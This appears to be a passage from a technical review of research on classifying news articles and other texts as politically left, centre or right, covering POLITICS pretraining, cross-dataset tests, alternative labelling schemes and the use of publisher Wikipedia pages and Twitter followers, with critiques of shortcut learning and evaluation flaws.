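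The story loss is meant to stop the model from relying on house style. A model that puts all of a publisher's articles close together has a high story loss, because the negative article is as close to the anchor as the positive one. But a model can bring both losses to zero and still rely on house style. Suppose it represents each article by its story and its publisher's side, which it infers from punctuation. The *Washington Times* and Breitbart reports on Trump's diagnosis then have the same vector. A Daily Kos report on the diagnosis differs in side, and a *Washington Times* report on taxes differs in story. If those differences exceed the margins, both losses are zero, even though the model has not assessed the politics of any article. This can happen because each article is labelled with its publisher's leaning.

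The finished model, also called POLITICS, beat RoBERTa on 9 of 11 tasks, but the size of the gain varied greatly. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Task | RoBERTa | POLITICS | POLITICS without the story loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides articles | 74.75 | 74.93 | 75.63 |
| Hyperpartisan news, three classes | 60.43 | 70.25 | 69.53 |
| Speeches in Congress | 67.25 | 70.86 | 71.50 |
| YouTube users | 67.98 | 78.73 | 79.02 |
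| Twitter users | 48.90 | 48.92 | 47.14 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 64.09 | 67.66 | 66.55 |

On AllSides articles, the extra training made almost no difference. Each article takes its publisher's label, and the test set contains later articles from the same publishers, so both models can do well by recognising the publisher. A variant trained to predict the left or right label directly, without triplets, scored 79.65 on the same test but was worse at judging attitudes towards particular people and issues.

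The YouTube result is better evidence that POLITICS learned something about politics. None of the test users appeared in the training set for that task, and their comments don't have a newspaper's house style, yet the score rose by almost 11 points. The score did not rise for Twitter users, which weakens the case somewhat.

Removing the story loss slightly raised the average score on the tasks that predict political leaning. The story loss may still discourage shortcuts, because losing a shortcut would lower scores on familiar publishers. New publishers would be a fairer test. When Devatine and colleagues tested POLITICS on new publishers, it beat RoBERTa by eight points, though its extra training may have included some of them.

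### Training on many datasets at once

A classifier trained on one dataset may learn that dataset's quirks. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* therefore brings together 12 datasets, including news, tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4. Two overlapped heavily with others, so the researchers used the remaining ten. They trained POLITICS and a larger model, DeBERTa V3 large, on nine datasets at a time, with up to 10,000 texts from each, and tested on the tenth.

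| Dataset left out of training | Classes | F1, POLITICS | F1, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides dataset of Baly and colleagues | 3 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Articles collected for POLITICS | 3 | 60.6 | 52.0 |
| CommonCrawl news articles | 3 | 58.0 | 45.9 |
| *Qbias* | 3 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 statements, first set | 3 | 45.9 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4 statements, second set | 2 | 86.5 | 96.2 |
| Media political stance (news) | 2 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
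| Party platforms | 2 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Podcast descriptions | 2 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
| Political tweets | 2 | 62.0 | 71.3 |
| Average | | 64.1 | 66.2 |

The models averaged 84.9 and 75.4 on the datasets they were trained on. DeBERTa has the higher average on left-out datasets only because five of them have no centre class, so guessing scores about 50 on those. On the five with three classes, POLITICS averages 54.1 and DeBERTa 50.1.

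A new dataset can still contain publishers the model has already seen. Several of these datasets take their labels from AllSides and cover the large American publishers, so a model could learn Fox News's style from one and use it on another. POLITICS had also received extra training on the articles collected for it, so that dataset was not really new to the model. The researchers picked the best version of each model by its score on other texts from the left-out dataset, which probably makes all these scores a little too high. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the models had learned the characteristics of particular publishers.

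DeBERTa's F1 on the AllSides dataset was 89.0 when that dataset was part of the training data and 64.3 when it was left out. Publishers the model hadn't seen are unlikely to explain all of that gap, since many AllSides publishers probably appear in the other datasets too. The datasets also differ in their dates, how people downloaded the text and when they copied the ratings.

Researchers could build a much better test from the same news datasets by pooling them, merging different names for the same publisher, and holding out whole publishers from the entire pool. This would also give them more publishers to test on.

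### Labels that don't come from the publisher

None of these methods corrects the labels, and an article's publisher is often a poor guide to its slant. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) instead labelled about 180,000 news articles by the party of the American politician who had shared each one on Twitter, so two articles from the same newspaper can have different labels.

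They trained RoBERTa on these labels and tested it on articles from familiar and new publishers, using five different splits of the data. Balanced accuracy averaged 83.1% on familiar publishers and 76.9% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. The six-point fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.139). For BERT on the AllSides dataset, the fall was 43 points. This task also differs from the AllSides one in having no centre class and far more training articles, but the result suggests that a classifier can apply most of what it learns to new publishers.

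Labels based on which politicians share an article have their own biases. Politicians probably share articles from friendly publishers more often, so the publisher still predicts the label to some extent. They also share news about the places they represent, so a classifier might learn to associate Seattle with Democrats. To check for this, Boxell and colleagues trained further versions on articles in which a language model had disguised places and similar clues. They also compared their main model with ratings from people who had not seen the publisher's name. The model identified the correct side for over 70% of the articles that these people found clearly partisan.

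A language model can also supply the labels. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) used three small open models to label individual sentences for loaded wording, a different task from classifying text as left or right. They gave each model up to eight human-labelled examples and kept the majority label for each sentence. They then trained one RoBERTa model on these labels and another on about 3,000 human-labelled sentences from the BABE dataset, and compared the two.

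The first two columns below use Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The last two show the share of test sentences on which the classifier behaved as it should.

| Source of training labels | BABE | BASIL | Same answer after one minority group replaces another | Detects added loaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.678 | 0.174 | 89.5% | 41.3% |
| Language models | 0.662 | 0.205 | 85.2% | 66.4% |

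Labels from language models, which are cheaper than human labels, worked about as well for training. The classifier trained on human labels had an advantage on BABE because its training data came from the same dataset. Neither classifier did well on BASIL, where annotators found loaded wording in only about 17% of the sentences the classifiers flagged. The classifier trained on language models' labels was better at detecting strong words, but its predictions were more likely to change when a name, place or group was changed. It also had ten times as much training data as the other classifier. With a similar amount, its score on BABE fell to 0.638.

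Horych and colleagues balanced their 48,330 sentences so that half were biased and half neutral within each of five political categories of publisher. Knowing a publisher's leaning therefore gave no clue to the label. Researchers could do something similar for left and right if they had article-level labels. With equal numbers of left, centre and right articles from every publisher, a classifier that recognised only the publisher would be right a third of the time. However, it would be hard to find enough left-wing articles at a publisher like Breitbart, and those articles might not be typical.

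Labels from language models can also carry the models' political errors into the new classifier. *Two Wrongs, No Right* reports that three models labelled too many texts about abortion "neutral" and underestimated the share opposing abortion or abortion rights by 24 to 40 percentage points. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to call much of that opposition neutral. The paper tested four changes to the prompt, but none fixed the problem for every model. A majority vote among the models wouldn't help either, because they made the same kind of mistake.

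*Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) also finds that language models show political bias when they judge news, but it measures this bias against human labels that may be biased too. People can check a sample of a model's labels, as they do for the *Media Bias Detector*. Its reviewers judge whether the model's answer is reasonable instead of labelling the article independently. This is faster, but a reviewer who sees a plausible answer first may accept it too readily. Having people label the sample before they see the model's answers would be a safer way to estimate how often it is wrong.

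### Telling the classifier about the publisher

Kamal and colleagues took the AllSides dataset and gave their classifier three kinds of information about each article:

- BERT turns the article into a vector.
- BERT also turns the publisher's Wikipedia page into a vector.
- A simpler program learns vectors for words from 867 speeches in presidential debates, then averages the vectors for the article's topics.

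The classifier joins the three end to end. A number *β* between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two outside sources, so the joined vector is

[article, *β* × Wikipedia page, (1 − *β*) × topics]

The best results came with *β* at 0.5. The program learns the topic vectors from both parties' speeches together, so the vectors have no party label.

These are the results on publishers missing from the training data. The last column is calculated from accuracy and mean absolute error, as before.

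| Information | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Reversals, share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 51.6% | 48.0 | 11% |
| Wikipedia page | 56.2% | 40.4 | 12% |
| Article and Wikipedia page | 68.5% | 62.9 | 29% |
| Article, Wikipedia page and topics | 73% | 72.9 | 10% |

The Wikipedia page alone gave higher accuracy than the article alone. Adding it to the article raised accuracy by 17 points but seems to have nearly tripled the share of reversals. It is odd for both to rise, and one of the error figures may be a misprint.

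The results for other values of *β* suggest that most of the improvement comes from Wikipedia. With *β* at 0, the classifier uses only the article and the topics, and its accuracy was 50.4%, slightly lower than with the article alone. With *β* at 1, it uses only the article and the Wikipedia page, and its accuracy was 64.7%. The table gives 68.5% for the same two sources, so a difference of a few points between these models is weak evidence that one is better. The topics do seem to help when the classifier also has the Wikipedia page, but accuracy fell to 58.7% when Kamal and colleagues compressed the topic vectors in a different way.

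Kamal and colleagues' comparison with earlier work is not fair. They say the baselines used the same data split, yet the scores they list for Baly and colleagues and for Devatine and colleagues are identical to those in the original papers. Baly and colleagues' 2020 paper used 12 test publishers, whereas Kamal and colleagues drew 7% of their 389 publishers at random, or about 27. Their score of 73% is one point above the best from 2020, and a different choice of test publishers could easily change the result by ten points. Their improvement over their own article-only classifier is better evidence, particularly because it appeared on all four publisher-disjoint splits they tried.

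The method also failed with another language model, DistilBERT, whose accuracy fell from 49.7% with the article alone to 32.3% with the outside knowledge added. The classifier had apparently stopped distinguishing between articles, since its macro-F1 fell to 16.3, exactly what a program gets by giving every article the same label when 32.3% of articles have that label.

Kamal and colleagues report that the method succeeded with RoBERTa, raising accuracy from 36.1% to 58.4%. But RoBERTa's starting score has the same fault. Its macro-F1 of 17.6 is what a classifier would get by giving every article the same label, if 36.1% of articles had that label. The 22-point gain is therefore measured against a classifier whose training had failed. The score for KHAN, an earlier system that also uses outside knowledge, has almost the same pattern.

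### What do a publisher's followers reveal?

Baly and colleagues had already tried outside knowledge in 2020. Besides Wikipedia pages, they used the short descriptions that Twitter users write about themselves. They collected up to 1,000 followers of each publisher, turned each follower's description into a vector and averaged them. These are the accuracies on their 12 new publishers, with BERT as the encoder:

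| Information about the publisher | Without the article | With the article | With the article after triplet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.75% | 51.41% |
| Wikipedia page | 41.86% | 41.90% | 49.75% |
| Twitter followers | 62.69% | 63.12% | 72.00% |

Followers were much more informative than Wikipedia. Adding the Wikipedia page to the triplet-trained article classifier didn't improve it, whereas Kamal and colleagues later got a much more favourable result. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because with only 12 publishers, one uninformative page can lower the score by eight points.

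Adding an article's vector to the descriptions of the publisher's followers raised accuracy by less than half a point without triplet training and by nine points with it. Baly and colleagues conclude that triplet training makes the vector complement the information about the publisher. They may be right, and an LSTM improved by a similar amount. But the test set had only 12 publishers, so better predictions for one of them could account for most of the gain.

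### Does outside knowledge remove the bias?

Kamal and colleagues say that their method mitigates algorithmic political bias, by which they mean that the classifier performs better on articles from new publishers. Their results support that for BERT. But if bias means judging an article by its publisher, the method is more likely to increase it. A publisher's Wikipedia page may describe it as conservative in the first sentence, and a classifier that learns to use such descriptions can judge an article by its publisher even if it was not trained on any of that publisher's articles.

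That is an advantage when rating publishers, because followers and encyclopedia entries are legitimate evidence about a publisher, as a graph of links can be. The method is less useful for obscure publishers, since 65 of the 389 had no Wikipedia page and new websites are even less likely to have one.

Using a publisher's Wikipedia page can lead a classifier to misrate articles that depart from the publisher's line. Suppose there are only two sides and the page shows for certain that the publisher is rated left-wing. In the AllSides dataset, 96.89% of article labels match the publisher's rating, so the classifier learns odds of about 31 to 1 that an article from this publisher is labelled left. It would label a conservative guest column "right" only if the column's words were more than 31 times as likely in a right-wing article as in a left-wing one. If the classifier were trained instead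 on labels from people who had read the articles, and 60% of those labels matched the publisher's rating, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1, and the text could easily outweigh the Wikipedia page.

### Scoring the exceptions separately

Overall accuracy hides this problem. If *A* is a classifier's accuracy on articles that match their publisher's label and *D* its accuracy on those that don't, its overall accuracy on the AllSides dataset is

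0.9689*A* + 0.0311*D*

A program that looks up each publisher's rating has an *A* of 100%, a *D* of 0% and an overall accuracy of 97%, while a classifier that reads every article and judges 70% of each group correctly has an overall accuracy of only 70%. Researchers should therefore report *D* separately, with and without the outside knowledge. If adding a Wikipedia page raises *A* but lowers *D*, the classifier has become better at rating publishers but worse at judging articles.

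The exceptions in the AllSides dataset aren't ideal for this, because a test set of 1,200 articles would contain only about 37 of them, giving a margin of error of 16 points, and some may be left over from old ratings. Articles labelled by people who didn't know the publisher would be better. BASIL is small, but annotators labelled half of its 100 Fox News articles something other than "right", and the 3,759 articles that raters scored for Braghieri and colleagues should contain many more exceptions.

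Swapping the outside information would be an even simpler test and would need no new labels. Researchers could leave Fox articles unchanged, replace Fox's Wikipedia page with HuffPost's, and measure how often the classifier's prediction flips.

Neither Baly and colleagues nor Kamal and colleagues report a separate score for the exceptions. In 2020, van den Berg and Markert did something similar, scoring a detector of informational bias by each BASIL article's own leaning as well as by its publisher. Giving the detector other reports on the same event raised its F1 from 42.66 to 45.50 on centrist articles and from 40.68 to 42.58 on left-leaning ones, with no significant gain on right-leaning ones. But the detector only finds biased sentences and does not identify which side they favour.

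Boxell and colleagues ran the closest test for left and right. They scored opinion pieces that politicians had written for the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. In both newspapers, their classifier placed the Republicans' pieces to the right of the Democrats' on average, which a program that recognised only the newspaper could not have done. But politicians' opinion pieces are about the easiest articles to recognise as exceptions to a newspaper's usual line, and the classifier had no Wikipedia page about the newspaper that might have biased its scores towards that line.
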